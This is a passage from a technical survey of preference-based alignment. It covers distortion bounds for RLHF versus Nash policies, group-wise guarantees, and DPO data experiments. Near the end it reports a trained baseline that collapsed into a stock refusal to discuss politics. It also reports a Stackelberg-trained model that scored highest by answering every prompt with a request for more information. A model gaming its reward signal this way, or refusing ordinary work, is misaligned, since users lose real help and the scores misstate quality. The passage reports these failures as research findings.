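Once $q\,\mu_{\min}^2$ reaches one, increasing $q$ by collecting more comparisons from the same annotators no longer reduces the first term, and only adding annotators does. Suppose a question divides the population 52 to 48, and about 40 contractors, the number used to train InstructGPT, each have a fixed opinion on it. The share of contractors on each side will typically differ from the population's by eight points, however many comparisons each contractor makes.

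### Assumptions behind the bounds

All these results depend on a model much simpler than a neural network. Zhu and colleagues assume rewards that are linear in fixed features, and note that their pessimistic method may not run directly on a neural network. Cui and Du treat every combination of options separately, and Gölz and colleagues consider a single prompt, so neither analysis lets comparisons on one prompt inform another. Real preference models rely heavily on generalising across prompts, which may let them learn from far fewer comparisons than these bounds require, or may introduce errors that the bounds leave out.

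The theorems also measure error against the annotators' preferences, so neither better coverage nor pessimism corrects for an unrepresentative group of annotators. If 60% of annotators prefer A but 60% of the model's users prefer B, 65 comparisons are enough to choose A with 95% confidence.

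## Worst-case theorems on how well a mixed population is served

More data and better coverage bring a policy closer to what the annotators' win rates imply. But a win rate mostly measures how many people prefer a response and contains little information about how strongly they prefer it. If 60% of users slightly prefer response A and the other 40% find it useless, a policy that always produces A can serve the population badly even if the developer knows every win rate exactly.

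### Measuring the loss

Gölz and colleagues put a number on this loss. In their model, each user has a utility $u(y)$ between 0 and 1 for every response to a prompt and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$$

Each user's choices follow a personal Bradley–Terry model, but the combined choices of a mixed population generally don't follow one. The parameter $\beta$ measures how sharply people choose, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $\beta=5$, a user prefers a response of utility 1 to one of utility 0 99.3% of the time, but prefers a response that is better by only 0.1 just 62% of the time. Because weak preferences produce nearly even choices, win rates contain some information about intensity.

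Let $U(y)$ be the population's average utility for a response and $U(\pi)$ the average over the responses that a policy writes. The distortion of a method is

$$\sup\;\frac{\max_{\pi'}U(\pi')}{U(\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that the method learns from unlimited comparisons, and the supremum runs over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that users always get at least half the average utility that the best policy would give them.

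Because every annotator has the same $\beta$ in the model, an annotator who chooses carefully looks the same as one who cares a great deal. The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Utilities of 0.1 and 0.2 differ by a factor of two, but adding 0.5 to both reduces the factor to 1.17.

### The Nash policy's guarantee

If $\beta$ is small, the curve $\sigma$ is almost straight over the relevant range, and win rates reveal differences in average utility directly. For larger $\beta$ the curve bends, but straight lines still bound it. Let $S=\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12$. For a utility gap $d$ between 0 and 1, $\sigma(\beta d)-\tfrac12$ lies above the chord $Sd$ and below the tangent $\tfrac{\beta}{4}d$. For negative gaps the two lines swap places. It follows that, for any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

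$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u-S\,v$$

If $u\ge v$, the left side is at most $\tfrac{\beta}{4}(u-v)$, which is no larger than the right side because $S\le\tfrac{\beta}{4}$. If $u<v$, the left side is at most $S(u-v)$, which is also no larger than the right side.

The right side is linear, so averaging over users turns it into a statement about average utilities. A Nash policy $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against every policy, including the policy $\pi_{\text{best}}$ with the highest average utility. Therefore

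$$0\;\le\;p(\pi^*\succ\pi_{\text{best}})-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\beta}{4}\,U(\pi^*)-S\,U(\pi_{\text{best}})$$

and rearranging gives

$$\frac{U(\pi_{\text{best}})}{U(\pi^*)}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{4S}\;=\;\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}\;=:\;F$$

With $\beta=5$, $F$ is about 2.5. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a user might choose a worst response over a best one 1% of the time, which corresponds to $\beta\approx4.6$ and $F\approx2.34$.

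The proof doesn't use the pair distribution, so with unlimited data the guarantee holds as long as every pair appears. It also holds with a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, if the same limit applies to both players and to the best policy. A Nash policy trained with a penalty instead of a limit has the same guarantee, but only against policies at least as close to the reference as it is. This can be a weak test, because a policy identical to the reference is compared only with itself and so meets the guarantee perfectly.

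The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because a preference can be recognized as weak only if people choose almost at random between similar responses. With $\beta=50$, a response with a utility lead of 0.1 wins 99.3% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from a lead of 1. But noisier choices require more comparisons. With $\beta=0.1$, a difference of 0.2 in average utility moves the win rate by only half a percentage point, so finding the better response with 95% confidence takes about 27,000 comparisons of that pair.

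### Populations that no method can tell apart

If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below $F$ for prompts with many possible responses. Gölz and colleagues prove this with populations that produce identical data.

In this example, $\beta=5$ and one response is special. About 20% of users have utility 1 for the special response and 0 for every other response. The other 80% have utility 0 for the special response and 0.1 for every other response. Minority users prefer the special response in 99.3% of comparisons and majority users prefer it in 38%, which averages to 50% across the population. All other pairs are also evenly split, since each user values those responses equally.

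The data therefore look like coin flips whichever response is special. With 100 responses, any method must choose the special one at most 1% of the time in at least one of the 100 possible populations. Users in that population get an average utility of about 0.08, while the special response would give them 0.20, or 2.4 times as much. With more responses and a smaller utility for the majority, the ratio approaches $F$.

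Two answers from each person would distinguish the special response from the others, even though all have the same win rate. If each person's answers are independent given their utilities, the special response wins both of two comparisons with different opponents 31% of the time, against 25% for any other response. This happens because the minority strongly prefers the special response, so its wins are more concentrated among the same people. A method that uses these correlations could find it, but RLHF and the Nash policy do not use them. Gölz and colleagues prove that the lower bound still applies to both when users make several comparisons.

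### RLHF without a KL limit

If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from one distribution $\mu$, RLHF without a KL limit always outputs the response $\hat y$ with the highest Borda score. This response is guaranteed to do at least as well as the best response $y^*$ on average against the responses in the data, but not to beat $y^*$ head to head. A bound on its utility therefore has to use the average utility $U(\mu)$ of the responses in the data.

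Since $\hat y$ wins at least half its comparisons on average, the linear bound gives $U(\mu)\le F\,U(\hat y)$. Since it also has at least as high a win rate as $y^*$, the same bound gives

$$U(y^*)\;\le\;F\,U(\hat y)+(F-1)\,U(\mu)\;\le\;F^2\,U(\hat y)$$

The distortion of RLHF is thus at most $F^2$. Gölz and colleagues also construct populations in which it exceeds $F$ for every $\beta$, and approaches twice $F$ as $\beta$ grows. Their formulas give the following values:

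| $\beta$ | Chance of preferring utility 1 to utility 0 | Nash policy | RLHF, no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 3.5 to 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 8.0 to 25 |

The guarantees are ranges because the upper and lower bounds that Gölz and colleagues proved do not meet. At low $\beta$ the two methods have nearly the same guarantee, so the choice between them matters mainly if people reliably pick the option they prefer, even when they prefer it only slightly.

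### How a KL limit can make RLHF much worse

A KL limit can rule out the response that RLHF scores highest, which leaves it to choose among responses whose order it may have learned badly. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially in $\beta$. Their construction uses three kinds of response, and a version with $\beta=5$ shows how it works:

| Users | Share | A | B | C |
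|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

A is much better than B on average, and 71% of people prefer it to B. Both almost always lose to C, but B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C because of the minority, while A wins 3.2%.

Suppose C makes up 99% of the sampled responses, and A and B make up half a percent each. Nearly every comparison involving A or B is then against C, so the fit closely matches their win rates against C and scores B above A. It predicts that 51% of people prefer B to A. This error does no harm as long as the policy can write C, which has the highest score and is also the best response.

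Now suppose the reference policy writes A and B half the time each and never writes C. A KL limit of $\log 2$ rules out C but still allows a policy to write only A or only B. The RLHF policy writes only B, which gives users an average utility of 0.03. A would have given them 6.5 times as much, and the Nash policy under the same limit writes A. The proof still holds if the reference policy's probability of C is above zero but small enough.

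When $\beta=10$ and A has a utility of 0.1 for the majority, a minority of 0.02% is enough to put B ahead, and the ratio rises to about 500. The example becomes more contrived, because A and B together must make up fewer than one in 10,000 of the sampled responses.

The Nash policy's advantage in this example requires a lot of data. With $\beta=5$, only one comparison in 20,000 is between A and B, so a developer would need about 300,000 comparisons to collect fifteen of them. Those fifteen would show the correct majority 96% of the time.

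### Pairs that come in chains

RLHF has no distortion bound at all if the two responses in a pair needn't come independently from one distribution. The proof by Gölz and colleagues uses three equally large groups and a sequence of responses, each of which a majority prefers to the one before. With $\beta=5$, the sequence begins like this:

| Response | Utility, group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Share who prefer it to the previous one |
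|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | n/a |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55% |

At each step, the group that likes the current response most loses all its utility, and the other two groups gain a little. The two gains produce a narrow majority but add up to less than the loss.

If almost all comparisons in the data are between neighbouring responses, the fitted scores rise along the sequence. They predict that 58% of people prefer response 4 to response 1, when only 44% do. RLHF without a KL limit then produces the last response, whose average utility falls towards zero as the sequence gets longer. The Nash policy stays within the factor $F$ because it also uses the rarely compared pairs, such as responses 1 and 4.

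Gölz and colleagues see a similar risk for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. The leaderboard compares new and highly ranked models more often than others, so its pairs aren't drawn independently from one distribution. The theorem doesn't show that the actual ranking is badly wrong, because the worst case requires a very particular arrangement of groups and pairs.

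### When the data come from the reference policy

The exponential example depends on C being common in the data and almost absent from the reference policy's output. Gölz and colleagues left open how bad RLHF can be if the same policy generates the compared responses and serves as the reference. They explain that the answer depends on the sizes of the reward gaps as well as the ranking, because a limited KL budget forces trade-offs between responses.

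*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) studies RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme fitted rewards before policy training. It proves that when the distribution of responses in the data matches the reference policy, the distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, as it does for the Nash policy. When they don't match, the distortion grows like $\beta B$ up to logarithmic factors, for a range of penalty strengths that the paper calls representative. Here $B$ is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the data and its probability under the reference policy.

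*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* therefore treats the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. But large mismatches arise easily with long texts. In the RLHF run that Ye and colleagues cite, $B$ would be above 25 if a developer collected new comparisons on the trained policy but kept the starting policy as the reference.

The exact factor is still unknown even without a mismatch, because a bound proportional to $\beta$ allows any constant multiple of the Nash policy's distortion. The result also doesn't cover RLHF without clipping. It weakens the case against RLHF, though, because disagreement among users isn't enough to cause exponential distortion in the clipped version.

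### Small changes in the population

Average utility can stay nearly the same while individual users fare very differently. The rankings of Anna, Ben and Carla show what the jumps that Munos and colleagues describe in the RLHF solution mean for users. Let each of the three now represent a whole group, and let every pair appear equally often:

| Anna's, Ben's and Carla's shares | RLHF solution | Nash policy writes A, B, C |
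|---|---|---|
| 34%, 33%, 33% | always A | 34%, 32%, 34% |
| 32%, 34%, 34% | always C | 32%, 36%, 32% |

When Anna's group shrinks by two percentage points, RLHF switches from her favourite response to the one she likes least. Replacing one person in a panel of 40 annotators shifts the shares by more than that. A KL penalty makes the change more gradual. With $\lambda=0.1$ and a reference policy that writes all three responses equally often, the probability of A falls from 38% to 25%.

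With only two responses and no penalty, the Nash policy also switches completely from one response to the other when the majority preference changes. If 51% of users prefer A to B, both it and the RLHF solution always write A, and the other 49% never see the response they prefer.

A policy can have the best possible distortion, 1, while almost half the users get nothing. If 51% of users prefer response A and the rest prefer B, and each user has utility 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other, always writing A yields an average utility of 0.51. No single policy can achieve a higher average, so the distortion in this population is 1. Xiao and colleagues call this kind of outcome preference collapse.

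### Different goals for a mixed population

Avoiding preference collapse requires either a goal other than average utility or different policies for different users. In one example, 70% of users have utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 for responses A, B and C, and the other 30% have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. Users always choose the response with the higher utility, and every pair of responses appears equally often.

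| Goal | Policy | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | Always A | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | B 91%, C 9% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Favourites in proportion to group size | A 70%, C 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Preference matching | A 53%, B 30%, C 17% | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| A separate policy for each group | A for the majority, C for the minority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

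Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for different types of user should maximise their average reward, and that learning that policy requires information about the annotators. If each comparison carries a group label, a developer can fit scores within each group and average them. In their earlier two-group example, the average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response is best however the pairs are sampled. The standard fit doesn't rank it first under every sampling scheme. Averaging assumes that reward scales are comparable across groups. A group that answers more consistently gets larger score gaps, and therefore more influence on the average.

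MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) clusters people by their preferences, fits a reward to each cluster and trains a policy for the cluster with the lowest reward. In the table, the policy would be the same if the minority were 1% of users instead of 30%. The method therefore depends less on how many annotators each group has and more on which groups can be identified from the data. A cluster that is very small or mostly noise can determine the policy for everyone else.

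*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes Kim and colleagues (2026) as seeking a policy that represents groups with different favourite responses in proportion to their size and limits what people can gain by misreporting their preferences. Win rates don't always determine those sizes. If half the population ranks A over B over C and half ranks C over B over A, people split evenly on every pair and nobody's favourite is B. People also split evenly on every pair if all six rankings are equally common, but then B is the favourite of a third of the population.

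Xiao and colleagues aim for preference matching, in which a policy's probabilities reproduce people's preferences between responses. If 51% prefer A to B, the policy should write A 51% of the time. The RLHF solution does this when $\lambda=1$ and the reference policy writes all responses equally often, because each response's probability is then proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the reference policy instead writes A 90% of the time, the same $\lambda$ leaves A at about 90%. With an even reference policy, a smaller $\lambda$ exaggerates the majority, and $\lambda=0.01$ raises a 51% majority to 98%.

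Matching is hard to defend when one answer is simply better. Suppose nine people in ten prefer a correct answer to each of nine wrong ones, and the wrong ones are equally popular. A policy that matches these preferences gives a wrong answer half the time. The method also starts from Bradley–Terry scores, so it can't match every win rate if no set of scores reproduces them all.

### Separate guarantees for overlapping groups

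Each of these policies gives all groups the same distribution over responses. Many chatbots could adapt their answers to individual users, using information such as saved instructions and memories of earlier conversations. Brodkey and colleagues use such information to achieve, for every group on a prespecified list, the same worst-case factor $F$ that the Nash policy achieves for the whole population.

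A separate Nash policy for each group would do this if the groups didn't overlap. But a user may be a woman, a parent and a coffee expert, and can receive only one response. A developer could train a separate policy for each combination of memberships, but $K$ groups have up to $2^K$ combinations, many with little data.

Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps a policy and a weight for each group. Each round of training has three steps:

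1. Observe a user's group memberships, and form a weighted mixture of the policies for those groups.
2. Ask the user to compare two responses.
3. Update the policy and weight of every group that contains the user. Responses that do well against the mixture become more likely, and groups whose policies do well against it gain weight.

The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds. With enough comparisons, no fixed policy within the KL limit has more than a small average advantage over it in any group. The earlier proof of the factor $F$ then applies to each group separately.

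Brodkey and colleagues also prove a tighter bound for groups that largely agree. Suppose a group's best fixed policy gives its members an average utility of 0.80, and giving each member their own favourite would raise the average to 0.85. With $\beta=5$ and unlimited data, the group's distortion is at most 1.11 instead of 2.5. If all members share a favourite that the KL limit allows, the bound approaches 1.

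The coffee study tested the method on ratings of four coffees from the Great American Coffee Taste Test. The researchers set aside about 10% of the ratings to choose groups, which left 3,369 respondents. They chose six overlapping groups, one containing everyone and the other five defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The rescaled ratings served as utilities. Each training respondent contributed one simulated comparison that followed the order of their ratings, with ties broken at random.

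The reference policy offered each coffee equally often, and the KL limit was 0.5, which allows at most about 73% on a single coffee. The researchers repeated ten-fold cross-validation ten times, with 50 random seeds per split, and measured average ratings among held-out respondents. For each run, they recorded the distortion of the group that fared worst relative to its own best fixed policy:

| Method | Average worst-group distortion |
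|---|---|
| GLHF with group information | 1.08 |
| Reference policy, no training | 1.12 |
| GLHF with one group for everyone | 1.25 |
| Nash policy | 1.28 |

A distortion of 1.08 means the worst-served group got about 93% of what its best fixed policy would have given it, compared with 78% under the Nash policy. The two methods differ in distortion by 0.202 (95% interval 0.151 to 0.253). GLHF with group information also had the lowest distortion in each of the six groups.

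The worst-off group fared better under the untrained policy than under either method that ignored group membership. Those methods raised the average rating across the population but lowered it for several groups.

GLHF chose its comparisons during training, while the Nash method used pairs chosen uniformly at random. This difference in how pairs were chosen explains little of the gap in results, since GLHF still scored 1.09 with random pairs. GLHF also beat the Nash policy when the simulated respondents sometimes chose the coffee they had rated lower, with worst-group distortion of 1.09 against 1.27 at $\beta=4$. When choices were very noisy, at $\beta=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, the version of GLHF with random pairs did slightly worse than no training.

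The theorem gives no useful guarantee for this study. In the main setting, respondents never choose against their ratings, which corresponds to an infinite $\beta$ and an infinite $F$. The sampling bound is also too loose: for a group that contains half the respondents, it would take about 385,000 respondents to guarantee with 95% confidence that any fixed policy's lead over GLHF in pairwise comparisons stays below ten percentage points. The good results are therefore evidence about these coffee drinkers and don't confirm the worst-case theory. The researchers also chose the groups by judgement and had already seen the coffee data.

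In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, played sixteen personas and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for the Nash policy. It was 1.74 for the untrained policy, partly because that policy gave a third of the probability to the two answers that were factually wrong. Neither study trained a language model, and both gave GLHF each user's correct group memberships.

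## Training experiments that vary the data or the solution concept

Training experiments measure these dependences in actual language models. Some change the comparison data and keep the training method fixed, while others keep the data and replace RLHF with a Nash or Stackelberg method.

### Response quality and contrast

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran DPO many times on the 8-billion-parameter supervised version of Tülu 3, changing only the preference pairs. The prompts came from two public collections, 4,603 from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback. A large reward model scored the candidate responses, and the researchers kept five per prompt, ranging from best to worst. They built the training sets from different combinations of these responses.

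Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline's and a correction removes the advantage of long answers. The win rates, averaged over three runs, were:

| Chosen response / rejected response | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Low / worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |
| Medium / worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
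| High / worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Best / worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best / low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best / medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best / high | 19.6% | 33.6% |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst quality added 2.9. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters most and that the rejected response has no consistent effect, but the UltraFeedback figures rise steadily as the rejected response gets worse.

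Better chosen responses also widen the quality gap within each pair, so the researchers tested the two effects separately. Raising the quality of the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap by keeping the chosen responses and using worse rejected ones added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Results on other tests varied less. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, stayed between 77.5% and 80.8% in all these versions. Every Open Assistant dataset lowered the model's accuracy at following checkable instructions, such as a word limit, from 74.3% to between 66.5% and 72.7%.

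Pan and colleagues offer a formula to explain the pattern. If the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If a response makes up 2% of the chosen responses and either 10% or 20% of the rejected ones, then with $\beta=0.1$ its weight shrinks by a factor of about ten million or ten billion. It nearly disappears in both cases, so very different sets of rejected responses can produce similar policies. But the weight depends as strongly on the rejected distribution as on the chosen one, so the formula doesn't explain why chosen responses should matter more in general. For example, if a response makes up 20% of the chosen responses, halving its share of the rejected ones from 10% to 5% raises its weight another thousandfold.

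A single reward model ranked all the responses in these experiments, so the labels contain no preference cycles. The differences between datasets therefore come from the responses that the policy learned to imitate or avoid, not from averaging over people who disagree, which causes the differences in Examples 1 and 2.

Developers also use reward models to filter human data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes a filter that removes pairs whose rejected response scores at least as high as the chosen one, because such pairs can make DPO overfit or become unstable. The filter can remove real disagreement along with mistakes. If 55% of annotators prefer A to B and the reward model scores A higher, the filter deletes the 45% of comparisons that favor B, so all the remaining ones favor A.

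### The number and mix of candidates

Pukdee and colleagues measured how the data affects the reward model rather than the policy. They sampled $N$ responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used a strong reward model to pick the best. They then trained a weaker reward model on pairs made up of the best response and one of the others. They measured the weaker model's accuracy as the share of test pairs it ranked in the same order as the strong model.

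A larger $N$ helped most when there were few pairs. Training on 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with $N=2$. But in a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, $N=2$ beat $N=8$ by up to 10%. With a large $N$, the chosen response is nearly always among the very best, so the data contain few comparisons between middling responses.

Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $N$ if labels are scarce, partly because, they say, a tournament can find the best of $N$ responses in about $\log_2 N$ comparisons. But that is the number of rounds. A knockout among 16 responses has four rounds and 15 comparisons, so 2,048 pairs would take 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 for the larger dataset with $N=2$. The advice works only if an annotator can pick the best of many responses at a glance, as may be possible with images.

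In another experiment, they fixed $N=4$ and made responses in a chosen quality range more or less common among the candidates. On a safety dataset, accuracy rose most when they added lower-scoring responses and fell substantially when they added high-scoring ones. On school maths problems, accuracy rose when they removed medium-quality responses and fell when they added high-scoring ones.

The earlier formula for best-of-$N$ data suggests a reason. In that formula, the fitted gap between two responses grows with the share of the output that ranks between them. With $N=4$, if the weaker response is better than 50% of the output and the stronger one is better than 60%, the gap is about 0.55. If the developer adds responses of intermediate quality so that the stronger one is better than 80%, the gap grows to 1.41, and the order fitted from a small dataset is less likely to be wrong.

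These results show that the mix of compared responses affects a reward model even when the same judge labels every pair. Pukdee and colleagues do not determine how much this effect changes the trained policy.

### Online and offline training

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested whether the source of the responses matters when the human comparisons are the same. They trained T5X models, an older Google family, with the IPO loss both offline and online. For the offline version, they trained the policy directly on stored pairs. For the online version, they trained a preference model on the same pairs and used it to judge new responses from the current policy.

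They repeated this on four datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes from Chatbot Arena. They used a separate preference model to measure each policy's win rate against a fixed baseline. Because a policy can score higher just by moving further from the supervised model, they compared policies at equal KL divergence from it.

In both versions, win rates first rose and then fell as the policies moved away from their starting point. At equal divergence the online policies generally did better, and their best result was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. The offline version's training settings came from a search, while the online version used one fixed set, so better tuning doesn't explain the online advantage.

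Tang and colleagues then tested several other explanations for the gap. Neither broader coverage nor higher response quality convincingly accounted for it, and it persisted with a different type of loss and with larger policies. Offline policies were better at telling which of two responses people preferred, but they wrote worse responses. Offline training did improve when a model close to the starting policy generated the responses in the dataset.

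Pan and colleagues later measured the effect of adding a small share of responses from the model being trained. With high-quality chosen responses, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share raised it to 39.2%. With low-quality chosen responses, the same shares raised it from 25.8% to 27.7% and 27.4%, respectively. But with the high-quality responses, the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are true, fell from 58.6% to 56.7% and 56.4%, respectively.

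They also tried refreshing only one side of each pair. The chosen responses stayed fixed, and the current policy wrote the rejected ones. They prove that this is close to ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses. Each DPO step raises $\log\pi(y^w)$ and lowers $\log\pi(y^l)$, and if $\beta$ is small, all pairs have nearly the same weight. When the policy itself writes $y^l$, the average push from the rejected side is zero:

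$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=0$$

In the experiment, DPO with only the rejected responses refreshed scored close to supervised training on the chosen responses, with 37.6% against 35.8% on UltraFeedback and 19.0% against 18.7% on Open Assistant. Offline DPO with the best and worst responses had reached 36.5% and 20.9%, so refreshing the rejected responses alone brought no consistent gain. In the online training that Tang and colleagues studied, the current policy wrote both responses.

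### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward

Comparisons can conflict even when annotators agree with each other, because developers ask them to judge different things. Anthropic, for example, has released one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. A developer who pools the two sets fits a single reward to both.

Suppose a user asks for help with something risky. Annotators who judge helpfulness prefer a full answer to a refusal 90% of the time, and those who judge harmlessness prefer the refusal equally often. If helpfulness comparisons make up 60% of the data, the full answer wins 58% of all comparisons and its reward is 0.32 higher than the refusal's. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that gives each response half the time, the trained policy gives the full answer 96% of the time. If helpfulness comparisons make up 40% of the data, the trained policy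 gives the full answer only 4% of the time, so its behaviour depends on how many comparisons the developer happened to collect for each purpose.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single score. In this example, the full answer would have a reward of about 2.2 under one instruction and −2.2 under the other, relative to the refusal. Its average reward would be zero if the two kinds of data were equally common, but the developer could detect a conflict from the wide spread.

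The win rate against the refusal would also be 50% if everyone were indifferent, so detecting that spread requires comparisons with other responses. A response with a reward of zero for everyone wins 95% of the time against a poor answer with a reward of −3 under both instructions, while the divisive response wins 84% of the time.

### Five attributes in place of five people

The main experiment by Pásztor and colleagues also combined different criteria. HelpSteer2 contains human ratings of each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers fitted a separate Bradley–Terry reward to each attribute, counting lower complexity and verbosity as better. They treated the five rewards as five equally common annotators, so a majority prefers a response if it has the higher reward on at least three attributes. On held-out pairs, the rewards agreed with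 the human ratings 78% of the time for verbosity but only 59% to 65% for the other four attributes.

To look for cycles, the researchers compared 20 responses to each validation prompt, five from each of four models. They found at least one cycle for 57% of the prompts. That is far below the rate for random preferences, since coin tosses on all 190 pairs would almost always produce a cycle. Errors in the five rewards can also create cycles, so the 57% doesn't measure human disagreement. Some of the prompts with cycles may still have a Condorcet winner, so a Nash policy wouldn't necessarily have to randomise on all of them.

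They then trained Qwen2.5, a small model with 0.5 billion parameters, with three methods. The figures below show how often the policy in each row was preferred to the one in each column:

| | Untrained model | RLHF baseline | Nash | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF baseline | 59.3% | | | |
| Nash | 72.1% | 60.7% | | |
| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% | |
| Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 60.5% |

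The Nash policy clearly beat the RLHF baseline and tied with the Leader. But the baseline was unusual because it maximised the average of the five reward scores, whereas standard RLHF would fit one Bradley–Terry reward to the pooled preferences. An average can favour a response that is worse on most attributes, such as one that gains five points on verbosity but loses one on each of the other four. The Nash method was trained on the number of attributes won, which the researchers also used to score the results.

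In fact the baseline had collapsed. Pásztor and colleagues report that it kept producing the same apology for being unable to discuss politics. Broken down by attribute, the comparisons with the untrained model show why that still scored well:

| Attribute | RLHF baseline preferred | Nash preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Lower complexity | 89% | 76% |
| Lower verbosity | 85% | 86% |
| Coherence | 52% | 73% |
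| Correctness | 39% | 63% |
| Helpfulness | 32% | 65% |

The Nash policy's 60.7% win rate was thus largely against a stock refusal. This Nash run avoided the baseline's failure, but the result is weak evidence of how Nash training compares with a working RLHF model.

The researchers also drew several responses from each model and kept the one that scored highest on a given attribute, as a user might when asking for another answer. With five draws from each model, the baseline's average win rate over the untrained model fell from 59% to 34%, because it repeated the same refusal and gained nothing from the extra draws. The Nash policy's win rate stayed at about 72%. The Stackelberg model revised its previous answer each time, and its win rate rose from 74% to 77%.

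The Follower's results also show that the Nash training fell short of its goal. Without a penalty, no policy can beat a true Nash policy more than half the time on average. The Leader and Follower together act as a policy that writes one response, revises it and submits the revision. This combined policy beat the trained Nash policy 59.4% of the time, so the trained Nash policy was at least nine points from an unpenalised equilibrium. The penalty in these runs was small, so most of the shortfall probably comes from incomplete training.

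In larger models, the Nash policy beat the Leader instead of tying with it, winning 62.3% of the time with 1.5 billion parameters and 63.8% with 3 billion. The Follower only about tied with the Nash policy, winning 51.1% and 49.3% of the time, respectively. Pásztor and colleagues note that the 3-billion-parameter Leader was still improving when training stopped.

Other results suggest that this preference function is a poor guide to quality. It gave the untrained 3-billion-parameter model a win rate of only 49.6% against the untrained 0.5-billion-parameter model. At 1.5 billion parameters, a model trained with one Stackelberg setting reached an 85% win rate over the untrained model, the highest in that test, by answering every prompt with a short request for more information.

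A larger test started from the same Tülu 3 model that Pan and colleagues used. Win rates on AlpacaEval were 35.0% for the Stackelberg Leader, 44.6% for the Follower, and 33.4% for the public version of Tülu 3 trained with DPO. The Follower's accuracy on checkable instructions was 61.9%, down from 67.5% for the starting model. The comparison with DPO doesn't isolate the effect of the solution concept, because the DPO model learned from responses and feedback supplied by other strong models, while the Stackelberg model learned from its own responses and a different judge. The test included no Nash or standard RLHF model trained with the same judge.

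### Nash training on summaries

Munos and colleagues included a working RLHF baseline. They trained a reward model and a preference model on the same human comparisons of summaries, then trained policies for 10,000 steps against one or the other. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model, judged 2,000 samples for each pair of policies, which gives a margin of error of about 2.3 points.

The Nash-MD versions differed in their opponent, which was a blend of the current policy and the supervised one:

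| Weight of the supervised policy in the opponent | Preferred to RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (supervised policy only) | 14.8% |

The best version beat RLHF by far more than the margin of error, and it beat every other policy in the test. But the results for weights of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375 fall and then rise by more than judging error would explain, so differences between training runs may account for several points.

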